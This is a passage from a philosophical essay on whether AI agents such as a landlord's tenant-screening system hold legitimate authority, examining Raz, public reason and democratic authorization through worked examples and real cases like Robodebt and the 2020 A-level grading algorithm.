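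Adams looks at authority from the commander's side. When a stranger in the street tells a smoker to stop smoking, a common response is "Just who do you think you are?" The advice is sound, but the stranger has claimed a superior position without being entitled to it. Adams argues that this position needs as much justification as the subject's deference does, and sets four conditions for it: duty, precedence, acceptance and trustworthiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the person in charge must be trustworthy enough and must recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do.

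Software may be reliable, but a program probably can't accept responsibility in the way Adams has in mind. Ana or the agent's supplier could accept it instead, for instance by giving tenants a named person who answers for the rules. A defender of Raz may say that trustworthiness is already part of the thesis, because people won't do better for long by following someone untrustworthy. This reply addresses bad results but not the smoker's complaint, which would be just as strong if the stranger were always right.

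Hershovitz argues that the thesis is also the wrong test for democracies. If software could write better parking rules than an elected council, residents might follow their own reasons better by obeying the software, yet many would think the council had the better claim to decide. Philosophers who base democracy on equality would say that an equal voice matters apart from the quality of the rules. Raz's defenders could appeal to the independence condition and argue that residents should sometimes decide for themselves even if they decide worse. But Raz wrote that condition for a person deciding alone, which is not much like casting one vote among thousands.

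*The Role of Authority* (Hershovitz 2011) locates authority in the roles people occupy, such as teacher, parent or chef. Justifying a chef's authority means justifying the practice of running kitchens that way. A better cook who walks in from the street has no authority there. A defender of Raz can reply that the practice is worth having partly because kitchen staff do better under it, so the normal justification thesis still helps justify the practice. Even then, the thesis supports the authority of whoever holds the role, who may not be the most competent person present. Letting agents already have a recognised role, but it is mainly to work for owners, and nobody expects applicants to take orders from them.

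Raz acknowledged in 2006 that his account might seem too thin. He later accepted that the normal justification thesis and the independence condition may not always be enough to establish legitimacy, so some of these objections could add to his theory rather than refute it.

### Finding out whether an authority is any good

The table of repairs assumes that Ana knows the agent's record. Raz holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form a reliable belief that it is legitimate. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that they usually can. The thesis may show only that it makes sense to act as if an authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. People may also have no way to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves. And what counts as acting well may be too vague for anyone to tell whether the authority improves matters.

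The third difficulty is serious for an agent that chooses tenants. Ana can eventually see whether a boiler failed, but she learns only how the accepted applicants behaved, not whether those she turned away would have paid, so part of the table stays empty. "A good tenant" is also vague. If it means someone who pays on time and never complains, an agent could earn an excellent record by avoiding people who report damp.

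A defender can reply that people recognise authorities without a complete record. Andy can't audit Eboo's past prescriptions, but he can check that Eboo is a qualified doctor and that other doctors treat Eboo as competent. Independent testing could serve the same purpose for AI agents. At present, Ben would have to find out which product Ana uses before he could look for test results.

People may defer to software without this kind of justification. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may acquire informal authority because users believe them to be more capable, whether or not they are. It also warns that AI can hide who is in control, since providers may keep more influence over their systems than they publicly admit. This informal authority is closer to Weber's belief in legitimacy than to the authority Raz defended. A tenant who obeys the agent's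 rota because "the computer must know" may still have a duty to follow it, but only because the rota helps.

### Ben and the evacuation

The normal justification thesis does not establish the agent's authority over Ben, because the thesis applies to directives and the agent's refusal to let him a flat was not one. The agent also acted on Ana's behalf, not his. If it predicts tenants' behaviour very well, its record may give Ana a reason to take its advice, and may even give it some authority over her. But that record gives it no authority over Ben, because helping Ana choose a better tenant does not help Ben follow his own reasons better.

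Ben may also have moral reasons, such as a reason to want all applicants treated fairly. Those reasons would do more to support the agent's authority if a housing charity used it to allocate homes by need. An applicant who believed in the scheme might have reason to accept a place on the waiting list instead of pushing ahead, and the agent might judge relative need better than any applicant could. Ana, by contrast, wants reliable rent, and Ben has no duty to help her get it.

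The agent could direct Ben to apply for a smaller flat because he can't afford this one. Even if it is right about his budget, people have strong reasons to choose for themselves where to live and what to give up for it, so the independence condition probably isn't met. Ben would be receiving advice, perhaps good advice, from an agent that works for someone else.

The thesis fits much better when an emergency service uses an AI agent to direct traffic away from a wildfire. Imagine 1,800 cars leaving a town by two roads, each of which can carry 1,000 cars an hour. If everyone takes the more familiar road, the last car will get out after an hour and 48 minutes. Each driver sees only the car in front, but the agent can see both roads and divide the cars evenly between them, which gets the last car out in 54 minutes.

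Here the agent issues real directives, based on the reasons drivers already have to escape and to avoid trapping other people. Few drivers have a strong interest in choosing their own route out of a fire. Pre-emption also has a clear purpose, because the plan works only if most people follow it without stopping to reconsider. A driver sent to the less familiar road might save a few minutes by disobeying while everyone else obeys, but would leave the others worse off. Raz's theory can explain why that driver should still comply, since the reasons that apply to them include doing their part in getting everyone out.

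The agent's authority would still be piecemeal. If a driver can see that a bridge on the assigned road has collapsed, the agent's instruction is a clear mistake and doesn't bind them. The agent's skill with traffic also wouldn't give it authority over whether a woman may stay behind with her dying father. And if the company that supplied the agent had secretly sold faster routes to a hotel chain, the other drivers could no longer be sure that the agent was acting on their reasons.

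Drivers couldn't check the agent's record during a fire. They would have to trust that the emergency service had tested it beforehand, and they would need some way to tell its messages from a hoax. The service's involvement also helps with Adams's objection, because an identifiable body accepts responsibility for the instructions. If a private company with better software began directing the same cars uninvited, drivers might still have good reason, and on Raz's view even a duty, to follow its instructions, but they could also reasonably ask who had put the company in charge.

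## Public justification: reasons the people affected could accept

Ben never agreed to let Ana's agent judge him, and its skill at choosing tenants doesn't benefit him. A defender of the refusal can still offer him reasons. Perhaps Ana's power over Ben is legitimate if she can justify it in terms he could reasonably accept, even if he hasn't accepted them. Philosophers call this *public justification*, and the kind of reasoning it allows *public reason*.

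The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places public justification between two more familiar standards. Consent theorists ask what people have actually agreed to. Others ask only whether a principle is correct, whatever the people living under it think. Defenders of public justification ask what people could accept, given that they will go on disagreeing about what is correct.

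### Rawls's principle of legitimacy

John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form. He was writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens are born into a society and together hold the power to coerce one another through its laws. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Citizens are free and equal, so none of them is naturally subject to another's authority.
2. Citizens who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life good.
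3. If some citizens impose laws that only their own contested beliefs support, they subject the others to their private judgment and fail to treat them as equals.
4. So citizens may exercise political power over one another only on grounds that all of them could reasonably accept.

*The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) sets a test for anyone who uses political power. That person must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient, and must reasonably think that other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons, as free and equal people who are not manipulated or pressured by an inferior social position. Rawls doubted that any reasons for slavery or for denying women the vote could pass this test.

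The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because if disagreement came only from ignorance or selfishness, the people who were right could correct everyone else. Rawls traced much of this disagreement to what he called the *burdens of judgment*: evidence conflicts, concepts are vague, and people with different experiences weigh the same considerations differently. Estlund gives the example of a Pope with direct access to God's will. Even if the Pope has that access, Catholics may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because an atheist can reasonably doubt it.

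Rawls held that when officials and citizens have argued from public reasons and then voted, the majority's decision is legitimate law and binds even those who preferred a different result.

### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Suppose a city is considering a rule that landlords must ignore debts more than six years old. One resident supports it because old debts are a poor predictor of who will pay rent now. Another wants people to have a fair chance of recovering from a bad year. A third supports it because her religion teaches the forgiveness of debts.

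On the *consensus* view, which Rawls held in a moderate form, only reasons that all reasonable citizens recognise can justify the rule. The first two residents can prefer different arguments, as long as each recognises that the other's has some weight. The third resident's reason doesn't count, because someone outside her religion has no cause to accept it. Rawls did allow citizens to make religious arguments in politics if they also offered public reasons in due course.

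Gerald Gaus defended *convergence*, the view that each person needs a sufficient reason to accept the rule but the reasons can differ. The religious resident's reason then helps to justify the rule to her, though not to her neighbours. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) also defends this view, which *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* describes as a minority position. Supporters argue that if the aim is to justify a rule to each person, there is no principled ground for ignoring the reasons that person really has. Critics such as Jonathan Quong reply that convergence itself relies on a controversial theory, that one person can be justified in accepting something for reasons that would justify nobody else.

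Under the consensus view, Ana needs one defence of her screening that any applicant can assess. Under convergence, she could give each applicant a different defence, which a language model would be good at writing. But a message written to persuade Ben might succeed without giving him a sufficient reason. Convergence theorists can reply that their test is whether he has such a reason, and that persuading him doesn't show that he does. Someone would then have to check whether each of thousands of tailored messages gives its recipient a sufficient reason.

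Both camps also have to decide whose objections count, since a landlord who wants to exclude a racial minority will object to any law against it. For Rawls, reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do, and they accept the burdens of judgment. The landlord fails the first condition, so his objection doesn't count. Gaus wanted to stay closer to actual people, so he asked what each of them would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own starting point. His account includes many more outlooks than Rawls's, which makes agreement on any particular rule harder to find.

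### From laws to loan decisions

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) applies the idea to automated decisions. In its example, a bank's software rejects a loan application and the customer demands a justification. The bank cites the past success of its machine learning methods, but the customer is sceptical of machine learning. If the bank's standards settle the matter, accountability becomes a formality, but if the customer's do, anyone with unusual standards can overturn even an accurate and careful decision. Binns proposes that the bank must justify its system on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, which constrains both sides.

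Two of Binns's examples concern housing. In the first, a rental agency trains a scoring system on the records of landlords who refused certain tenants because of their religion. The system may repeat the pattern without anyone intending it. Since the landlords could not have justified those refusals publicly, the agency can't justify the system's refusals either. In the second, the agency removes the bias, and an applicant whose religion used to be an advantage now finds it harder to rent. That applicant has no valid complaint, because religion was never a publicly acceptable reason for favourable treatment.

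The constraint covers factual claims as well as values. Women may on average drive more responsibly than men, but being a woman doesn't cause responsible driving, and people disagree about whether such a correlation justifies treating someone differently. Ben's year out of work raises the same issue. The agent may have learned that gaps in employment often precede missed rent, perhaps because people who lose their jobs run out of money. But Ben left work to nurse a parent, so he can accept that the correlation exists and still reasonably ask why it should count against him.

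If a company can say only that a neural network produced the result, Binns suggests, we may decide that its justification fails by default.

### Where public reasons run out

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that Binns stretches public reason too far. Rawls meant it mainly for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, partly because he wanted public reasons to be *complete*, meaning enough on their own to answer most of the questions people put to them. Citizens can agree that everyone should have freedom of speech, but they are less likely to agree on how a court's risk score should balance jailing people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who would. Stone and Mittelstadt think that designing an automated system involves many such choices, and that reasonable people will have to make them on private grounds.

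Tenant screening involves the same choice. Imagine 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would default on the rent, and two rules for deciding whom to refuse.

| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 300 | 120 |
| Defaulters refused | 80 | 50 |
| Good tenants refused | 220 | 70 |
| Defaulters accepted | 20 | 50 |

The lenient rule accepts 150 good tenants whom the strict rule would refuse, but it also accepts 30 more defaulters. That is five good tenants for each extra defaulter, so the strict rule is better only if one default is worse than five mistaken refusals.

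Suppose someone puts the harm of a default at £6,000 and the harm of a mistaken refusal at £1,000. The 30 extra defaults cost £180,000 and the 150 extra refusals £150,000, which favours the strict rule. If the harm of a mistaken refusal is £1,500 instead, the refusals cost £225,000, which favours the lenient rule. People can differ over these figures without being selfish or confused. They may disagree about how soon a rejected applicant finds another home, whether owners recover their losses by raising everybody's rent, or whether an owner's loss and the loss of a possible home belong on the same scale at all. The idea that citizens are free and equal doesn't determine which figures to use.

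Public reasons can still eliminate some rules. A third rule that refused 300 applicants but caught only 50 defaulters would turn away 250 good tenants, 30 more than the strict rule, and accept 30 more defaulters. Neither owners nor applicants would have any reason to prefer it. A rule that favoured one religion would also be eliminated, however well it predicted defaults.

Philosophers call public reason *indeterminate* when it yields no answer and *inconclusive* when it supports several answers without determining which is right. In the screening example, public reason is inconclusive. Stone and Mittelstadt are right that it can't set the threshold, but it does narrow the range of acceptable thresholds.

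### Two ways to fill the gap

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two exceptions to their objection. One is a setting where the people affected already share many beliefs, such as a single profession. The other comes from Gabriel (2022). *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* argues that some AI systems are now part of what Rawls called the *basic structure* of society. The basic structure is the set of major institutions, such as the legal system and the economy, that assigns rights and divides the benefits of cooperation.

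Gabriel gives two grounds for holding a practice to principles of justice, and thinks both now apply to many AI systems. The first is the need to preserve *background justice*. Many separate transactions, each acceptable in itself, can add up to inequality so great that poorer citizens have to take whatever terms they can get. Systems that allocate credit, insurance and welfare influence whether this happens. The second is that the practice profoundly affects people's life chances, for example their access to housing and loans. Gabriel concludes that, in some public contexts, an organisation can't justify its AI system by its private goals alone. It must also offer a public rationale, test the system before using it, and explain its performance in non-technical language.

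This supports asking for public reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be complete. Rawls's principles give some extra guidance. One of them permits inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. If the good tenants whom the strict rule rejects are mostly poor, this principle seems to favour the lenient rule. But if defaults push up rents at the cheap end of the market, it may favour the strict one, so the choice still depends on disputed facts. Gabriel's claim also fits tenant screening across a whole city better than one owner with 40 flats.

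A second reply is that public reason is often inconclusive, but that this is not a problem. If several rules are publicly justifiable, people can choose among them by a method that is also publicly justifiable. A panel of owners and tenants might pick the threshold after seeing the figures in the table. Or the agent might accept everyone who passes the strict rule, refuse everyone who fails the lenient one, and hold a lottery for those in between. Ben could think the panel chose badly and still accept the way it chose, just as people who voted against a law can accept it.

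The reply works only if the method is fair in practice. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem* points out that when public reason supports several conclusions, people can argue for whichever one suits their private interests. Ana could choose the strict rule because it makes her more money, then defend it as protecting other tenants from higher rents. Her argument would be a public reason, even though it wasn't her actual reason for choosing the rule. So someone other than Ana needs a say in the choice.

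### Whether Ana owes anyone public reasons

Ana may choose her dinner guests for any reason or none. If she doesn't invite Ben because she finds him dull, he can't demand a justification that every reasonable person could accept. Stone and Mittelstadt give the similar example of a girl who may choose her birthday dinner regardless of what her brother wants. Binns mentions the choice of romantic partners. Dating services match people by gender and sexuality, and people generally accept this. Binns also thinks governments may have to meet stricter standards than companies.

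Rawls would have placed most of Ana's choices outside public reason. He applied it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and exempted private associations. *The Scope of Public Reason* (Quong 2004) finds no good argument for limiting public reason to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. It considers extending public reason to every political decision by which citizens coerce one another, but even that broader scope would not cover renting out a flat, which isn't a political decision.

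Some philosophers connect public justification with coercion in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes Charles Larmore's view that it concerns the respect people owe one another where coercion is possible. If Ben moved into the flat anyway, Ana could have the police remove him, so her refusal is backed by coercion. But the police would also remove an uninvited dinner guest, so coercion can't be what distinguishes the flat from the dinner.

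The stakes are a better candidate, because Ben needs somewhere to live more than he needs a dinner invitation. The two choices also have different purposes. A dinner party is worth having partly because the host likes the guests, but a tenant's rent is worth the same to Ana whether or not she likes the tenant. Ana also advertised to strangers, who spent time applying and handed over their bank statements because they expected her to consider their applications. Someone who takes a lodger into her own home is closer to the dinner host, since she will share a kitchen with the person she picks.

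A follower of Rawls can accept all of this and still say that Ana owes Ben no public reasons. Lawmakers need public reasons for the law that lets owners choose their tenants and limits how they may do it, but owners can act on their own reasons within that law. On this view, Ben should take any complaint about the minimum income or the strict threshold to the legislature.

Binns's reply to this division of labour is that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that nobody may notice a system breaks an anti-discrimination law until its owner has to account for it. This seems right for a ranking that even Ana can't understand, but less convincing for a fixed minimum income, which legislators could easily have considered and allowed or banned.

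### Objections to the whole approach

Every version of public justification appeals to what people would accept if they were more reasonable, because real people have prejudices and make mistakes. David Enoch thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the theorist idealizes people only slightly, the idealized people may still reject rules we are confident are right, such as a ban on racial discrimination. If the theorist idealizes them a great deal, it is hard to see why their acceptance should matter to real people. Suppose Ben rejects the screening rule, and Ana's lawyer tells him that a more reasonable Ben would have accepted it. The lawyer is in effect just telling Ben that he is wrong about the rule.

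Some defenders look for a moderate amount of improvement that avoids both problems. Others deny that public justification was meant to imitate consent. If the aim is fair terms between people who disagree, the terms can be fair to Ben even though he rejects them. This second reply is more convincing, but it means Ana can no longer say that the rule respects Ben's own point of view, only that it treats him fairly.

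Steven Wall and other critics argue that the principle is self-defeating, because it rules out anything that some reasonable people could reject, and some reasonable people reject the principle itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main responses. The first is that the principle doesn't have to meet its own standard, because it only states a condition on the use of power and doesn't coerce anybody. Critics answer that it has practical effects, since people use it to decide whether someone may coerce or resist. The second response is that the principle meets the standard, because all reasonable people share a value, such as justice or respect for persons, that supports it. But a value stated vaguely enough for everyone to share may not support the principle, and if defenders define "reasonable" to include accepting the principle, then all reasonable people accept it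 only by definition.

Estlund concedes more to the critics and argues that the principle must itself be asserted as true. Someone who accepts this can still defend public justification as the right way to treat people who disagree about most other things, but can no longer present it as neutral between all philosophical views.

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, supports *justificatory neutrality*, the aim of governing on grounds that people broadly share without taking sides between their ideas of a good life. Legislators can often approach it by banning the worst conduct and saying nothing about the rest. Lazar gives three reasons why neutrality is harder for companies that use algorithms to run online platforms. They have to decide far more, including which posts or sellers to rank above others. They also have less room to permit something without endorsing it, because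 users can do only what the software makes possible. And when platforms have tried a hands-off approach, the results have usually been toxic.

Ana's agent isn't a platform, but the first reason applies to it. Ana can set a minimum income without judging whether caring for a parent is a good use of a year. Software that ranks all the applicants has to count that year against Ben, count it in his favour or ignore it, and each option implies a judgement about the year's value. Lazar concludes that even if designers can't achieve neutrality, they should aim for liberal pluralism, based on liberty, equality and collective self-determination. That gives Ana something to aim for, but people will again disagree about how to weigh those values.

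### Justifying a decision and explaining a model

When people ask an AI system for reasons, engineers often explain how the model reached its output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that this is usually the wrong thing to provide. They distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. An explanation should supply motivating reasons, but a justification needs normative ones.

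Babic and colleagues discuss an algorithm that decides who receives donated organs. Patients need to know whether the pattern of distribution is acceptable, and they can't learn that from a description of the calculations. If the algorithm were simple, open and fair, except that it lowered a patient's chances for driving a red sports car, everyone could understand it and see why they shouldn't trust it. People do trust paracetamol, although scientists can't fully explain how it works. Babic and colleagues propose that a model is justifiable if there is a sufficiently acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms that people can expect from its use. They think a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

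They are also sceptical of many of the available explanations. A common technique, LIME, builds a simple model that gives the same answer as a complex model in one particular case. If a bank has refused Steve a loan, the simple model may show that a higher income would have changed the result. The next applicant would need a different simple model, and neither shows how the original works.

Even so, a justification can't always replace an explanation. Suppose the agent rejected Ben because of his religion, and Ana then finds that his income was too low anyway. The income rule would justify a refusal, but the agent still discriminated against Ben, and only evidence of how it reached its decision will show that.

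In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk develops the idea of justification for governments that use algorithms. An official could justify any of five things: the result in one case, the rule behind it, the goal the system pursues, how well its developers trained it for that goal, and its effects on society. Most technical explanations deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to concentrate on the other three in a *system-level justification*, which would connect design choices to moral and political values in language the public can understand.

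Britain's A-level results in 2020 show why public justification might matter. With exams cancelled because of the pandemic, the government used an algorithm to predict grades from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of the students. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and strong students at large state schools lost the most. Telling one of them that a higher rank would have meant a better grade would have been accurate but beside the point. The public became angry once it learned that officials had designed the system to limit grade inflation and match past averages, and which schools that choice had hurt most. The head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. According to Pamuk, the education secretary had properly authorized the algorithm and it broke no law.

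Openness alone doesn't ensure public justification. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania published a great deal about the tool it uses to screen reports of child abuse and neglect. Researchers used that information and reached different conclusions about whether the tool was racially biased. But according to Pamuk, officials never publicly justified the trade-offs in its design to the families most affected.

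Pamuk disagrees with Binns about who decides whether a justification is good enough. Binns appeals to what reasonable people could accept, which Pamuk thinks gives actual citizens too small a role. Pamuk wants officials to defend their systems in hearings, legislatures and the press, where citizens can reject the defence and punish the people responsible. Ana holds no public office, so Ben has no such forum unless a regulator or council creates one.

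If one existed, Ana could tell it that her agent aims at steady rent, that its strict rule turns away 220 good tenants to catch 80 defaulters, and how many of the 220 had taken time off to care for a relative. Applicants and their neighbours could then debate whether those figures are acceptable. Ben would still want to know about his own case, because figures about the whole system would not show whether the agent had confused him with another man of the same name.

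## Authorization by those subject to the power, and their means of checking it

Ana authorized her agent and benefits from it. On a democratic view of legitimacy, she is the wrong person to give permission. The people subject to a power have to authorize it together, through a procedure that gives each of them an equal say. Ben must have had the same chance as everyone else to shape the rules for owners who use software to choose tenants. He doesn't have to agree to the agent himself, and the reasons for using it don't have to be acceptable to every reasonable person. Stone and Mittelstadt consider this approach more promising and more widely applicable than consent or public reason.

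### The argument from equality

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff base democracy on equality. As Stone and Mittelstadt present the argument, lost freedom can't be the main objection to power, because people who live together want incompatible things and any arrangement will frustrate some of them. The objection is that some people decide for others, which places them above those others. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

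1. People are moral equals, so nobody has a natural claim to stand above anyone else.
2. Someone who makes decisions for others, when they have no comparable influence in return, stands above them.
3. If everyone has equal influence over who holds a power and on what terms, its holder no longer stands above the rest.
4. So people can live under a power as equals if they have authorized it through a procedure that gives each of them an equal say.

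Equal influence means that each person can affect the result as much as any other. It doesn't guarantee a good result, or one that everybody likes. If a city votes 600 to 400 to allow automated screening, and Ben is one of the 400, he is on the losing side, but his vote counted as much as anyone else's.

The four steps show that an equal say removes the objection, but not that it's the only way to remove it. If Ben had 20 similar flats to choose from, no single landlord would have much power over him, and he might not need a vote on how landlords pick their tenants. The argument is strongest where people can't easily go elsewhere.

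Representatives seem to be a problem for the argument, since a member of parliament has far more influence than a voter. Kolodny answers that representatives should depend on voters, who should choose them, decide which policies they carry out, and be able to contest what they do. No existing democracy fully achieves this, and owners with money and spare time usually have more influence on housing law than their tenants. Viehoff treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. Some procedures are too unequal to confer any, but a law from an unequal legislature can still have some legitimacy, though less than if tenants had been heard equally.

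### Lazar's argument for publicity

Lazar also bases the right to hold power on authorization by the people under it, and adds that they must be able to find out what its holder does with it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unless the ends are overwhelmingly important, exercising power over others is permissible only if it serves justified ends, follows proper procedure, and is in the hands of someone with a right to it.
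2. A power meets the conditions on procedure and right only if the people who authorize it can determine that it does.
3. They can determine this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So people who exercise power through a computer system must ordinarily be able to explain how it reaches decisions.

The second premise is the *publicity requirement*. The practical reason for it is that nobody can hold an official to rules if they can't tell whether the official broke them. Lazar also thinks secrecy damages equality directly, because people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals don't have an equal relationship with it, even if its staff follow every rule.

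Lazar also compares authorization with consent. Suppose you lend someone your car while you are abroad, and your neighbour sees a stranger about to drive it away. Unless you told the neighbour or gave the borrower your keys, the neighbour seems to have reason to intervene. Authorization likewise has to be public for other people to respect it. They also need to know whether it is still in force, since they can't withdraw a permission they have lost track of.

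In one of Lazar's examples, a town appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, using a secret system that keeps no record. One of them then orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables any authority, because neither you nor they can establish that they have it. One could instead say that the constable has authority but can't prove it, like a police officer who has lost their badge. For most purposes the difference is small, since either way you have no good reason to obey. It matters more for Ana, because on Lazar's reading, hiding how her agent works could make its power illegitimate, while on the other reading it would only stop people from finding out whether the power was legitimate.

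Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the individuals they make decisions about. They have to be able to explain the system, or a particular case if someone asks, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but they don't have to explain every decision in advance. Sometimes they can give the explanation privately to the community's representatives. For example, an army should tell the civilians who oversee it how it selects targets, but it shouldn't tell its enemies.

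This also answers the worry that applicants would cheat if they knew exactly how the agent scored them. Ana could show the details to a regulator and give applicants only the main rules. But a regulator's approval of the whole system wouldn't help Ben find a mistake in his own file.

### The procedural limits

In Lazar's account, proper procedure sets limits on what the holder of a power may do, how they may do it, and whether they can keep it. The table applies those limits to Ana's agent.

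| Limit | What it requires | What it could mean for Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope | The holder uses the power only for a defined purpose, and no more than that purpose needs | The agent chooses tenants, but doesn't score them for other owners |
| Known rules | People can learn the rules in advance | Applicants see the minimum income before they apply |
| Like treatment | Morally irrelevant differences don't affect the result | An applicant's religion makes no difference |
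| Reasons | A person who loses out can see the evidence and respond to it | Ben learns that his year out of work counted against him |
| Appeal | Someone can challenge the decision and hold its maker to account | A person with power to reverse the refusal looks at it again |
| Removal | The community can take the power away | A regulator can stop Ana from using the agent |

Australia's Robodebt scandal illustrates why people need to see the rules a system actually applies. An automated system sent thousands of people notices demanding that they repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that it relied on averaging their incomes, which Lazar says it should not have done. Averaging can make people appear to owe money when they don't. For example, someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those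 when they properly claimed benefits.

Investigators can test whether an agent treats like applicants alike by changing one detail of an application and running it again. If Ben's result changes when only his stated religion does, the agent has discriminated. The test is less useful for detecting discrimination through other facts, such as a postcode where most residents share a religion. A similar test can show whether the agent's decisions are fragile. If moving Ben's start date by a day turned a refusal into an acceptance, the agent would be hard to defend even if its overall record were good.

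Lazar also wants an audit trail that leads from a decision back to the people who authorized it. A delegation token can show that the agent acted for Ana, but the trail has to continue to the law that allows her to choose tenants this way. The trail should show what each person contributed, so that Ana and her supplier can't both blame the software.

### Whether letting a flat is Ana's own business

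Lazar makes an exception for decisions over which one person is rightly sovereign, such as some gifts and some deeply personal choices about relationships. Someone making such a decision, like Ana choosing her dinner guests, owes nobody a particular answer.

Laws against discrimination already give Ana less freedom in choosing tenants than in choosing guests, since she can't refuse applicants because of their race. Owners may still feel that the two choices are the same kind of decision, and Ana could argue that she is sovereign within the limits of the law. That is plausible for someone who lets a spare flat to a friend at half the usual rent, which is partly a gift, but much less so for someone who lets 40 flats to strangers at the market price.

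Even if the exception doesn't cover Ana, it still matters that she is not a public official. Lazar distinguishes between power exercised in the community's name, on its behalf, and by its leave. Governments act in its name. A company acts on its behalf when it does a job that a public authority could have done, such as enforcing copyright online. Ordinary market power, including Ana's, exists by the community's leave. People with this kind of power must be able to show that they have that leave, but Lazar says the procedural standards may not apply to them, depending on the details.

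Lazar's argument therefore requires less of Ana than the table might suggest. If the city paid her to house homeless families and let her agent choose among them, she would be acting on the city's behalf, and all the limits would apply. When she rents to private tenants, each limit has to be justified by what is at stake for them and how little they can do to protect themselves. That justification is fairly strong for housing, and the community can write the limits into law by attaching conditions to the permission it gives.

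### Arneson and good results

Stone and Mittelstadt attribute to Richard Arneson, among others, the view that a power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. On this view, people need an equal say only where that produces better decisions. Lazar rejects this view and the related idea that competence alone gives someone a right to rule. He argues that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator simply because he is a dictator.

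The dictator example may be convincing partly because we doubt that he will stay wise and kind. Lazar encourages this reading by adding that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used well for long. Arneson could agree with that, since it makes democracy a means to good results. To separate the two views, we have to imagine two cities that have the same screening rules and where tenants always do equally well. In one, a software company writes the rules and nobody can change them, while in the other, residents write them and can revise them. If the second city still seems better, results are not all that matters. Many people will think it is better, but the example won't persuade someone who sees the vote as an empty ceremony.

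The objection is harder to dismiss in medicine, where most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that researchers can test treatments in controlled trials, and that patients have reason to trust doctors whose interests match theirs. Ben has neither assurance, because Ana's records can't cover the applicants she rejected and her agent works for her. So a follower of Arneson should also want outsiders to be able to check the agent, because otherwise nobody knows whether its results are good.

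### Himmelreich and the need for new authorization

Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to "democratize AI". According to Stone and Mittelstadt, one of his arguments is that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because organisations use it within systems that are already coercive, or don't make coercion more pervasive by using it. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coercion is the wrong test, and that the right one is whether automation has brought in a new party or changed the power.

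Himmelreich's argument works well for the minimum income rule, which Ana could always have applied by hand, but the reply works better for the supplier whose model sets the criteria for a promising tenant. Stone and Mittelstadt's test still needs some limit on what counts as new. If Ana's human letting agent retires and another takes over, one of the parties has changed, yet nobody thinks parliament has to approve the replacement. The natural explanation is that the law already permits owners to employ letting agents in general. The dispute is then whether that permission extends to a software company whose ranking affects applicants to many owners at once.

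The two sides are closer on what to do about it. Himmelreich suggests working through existing legislatures and regulators, and Stone and Mittelstadt agree. They use the same idea to answer the complaint that democracy would be hopelessly slow if people had to vote on every use of AI. One general law can authorize millions of private decisions. For example, parliaments pass laws about who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, and insurers set premiums within those laws.

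A law on tenant screening could likewise require suppliers to hold a licence, forbid them to use applicants' social media posts and give applicants a right of appeal, while leaving engineers to build the model. This also meets the objection that voters lack technical expertise, because voters would decide who may hold the power and within what limits, not how to write the software.

In practice, the division of labour is less clear, because some choices that look technical are political, such as how strict to make a screening rule. Lawmakers who leave that choice to engineers have delegated a political decision, perhaps without realising it.

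General laws can also give more power than anyone intended. Many governments protect online platforms from liability for pirated material if they remove it promptly. Lazar points out that this gives platforms an incentive to remove too much, which in effect rewrites copyright law without permission. A law that fined owners for their tenants' behaviour could similarly push screening agents to refuse any applicant who looked slightly risky.

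Deciding who gets a say is also difficult. If Ben is moving from another city for work, he can't vote for the council that regulates landlords where he wants to live. A national law would give him a vote on the rules, but it wouldn't help an applicant who isn't a citizen.

### Opacity, missing authorship and weak review

Existing AI systems often lack this kind of public backing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* identifies three recurring problems. The systems are opaque, so even correct decisions look arbitrary to the people affected. Private companies write rules that govern the public but that no institution representing the public has adopted. And government agencies that automate decisions may leave records too thin for a court to review.

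Companies can improve their procedures without giving the people subject to their power a say in the rules. Meta set up an Oversight Board that, like a court, reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasoning. The board can make Meta's use of its power less arbitrary, but it doesn't justify Meta having that power. Ana could likewise appoint a retired judge to hear complaints about her agent. Applicants would probably be better off, but they still would have had no say in the rules the judge applied.

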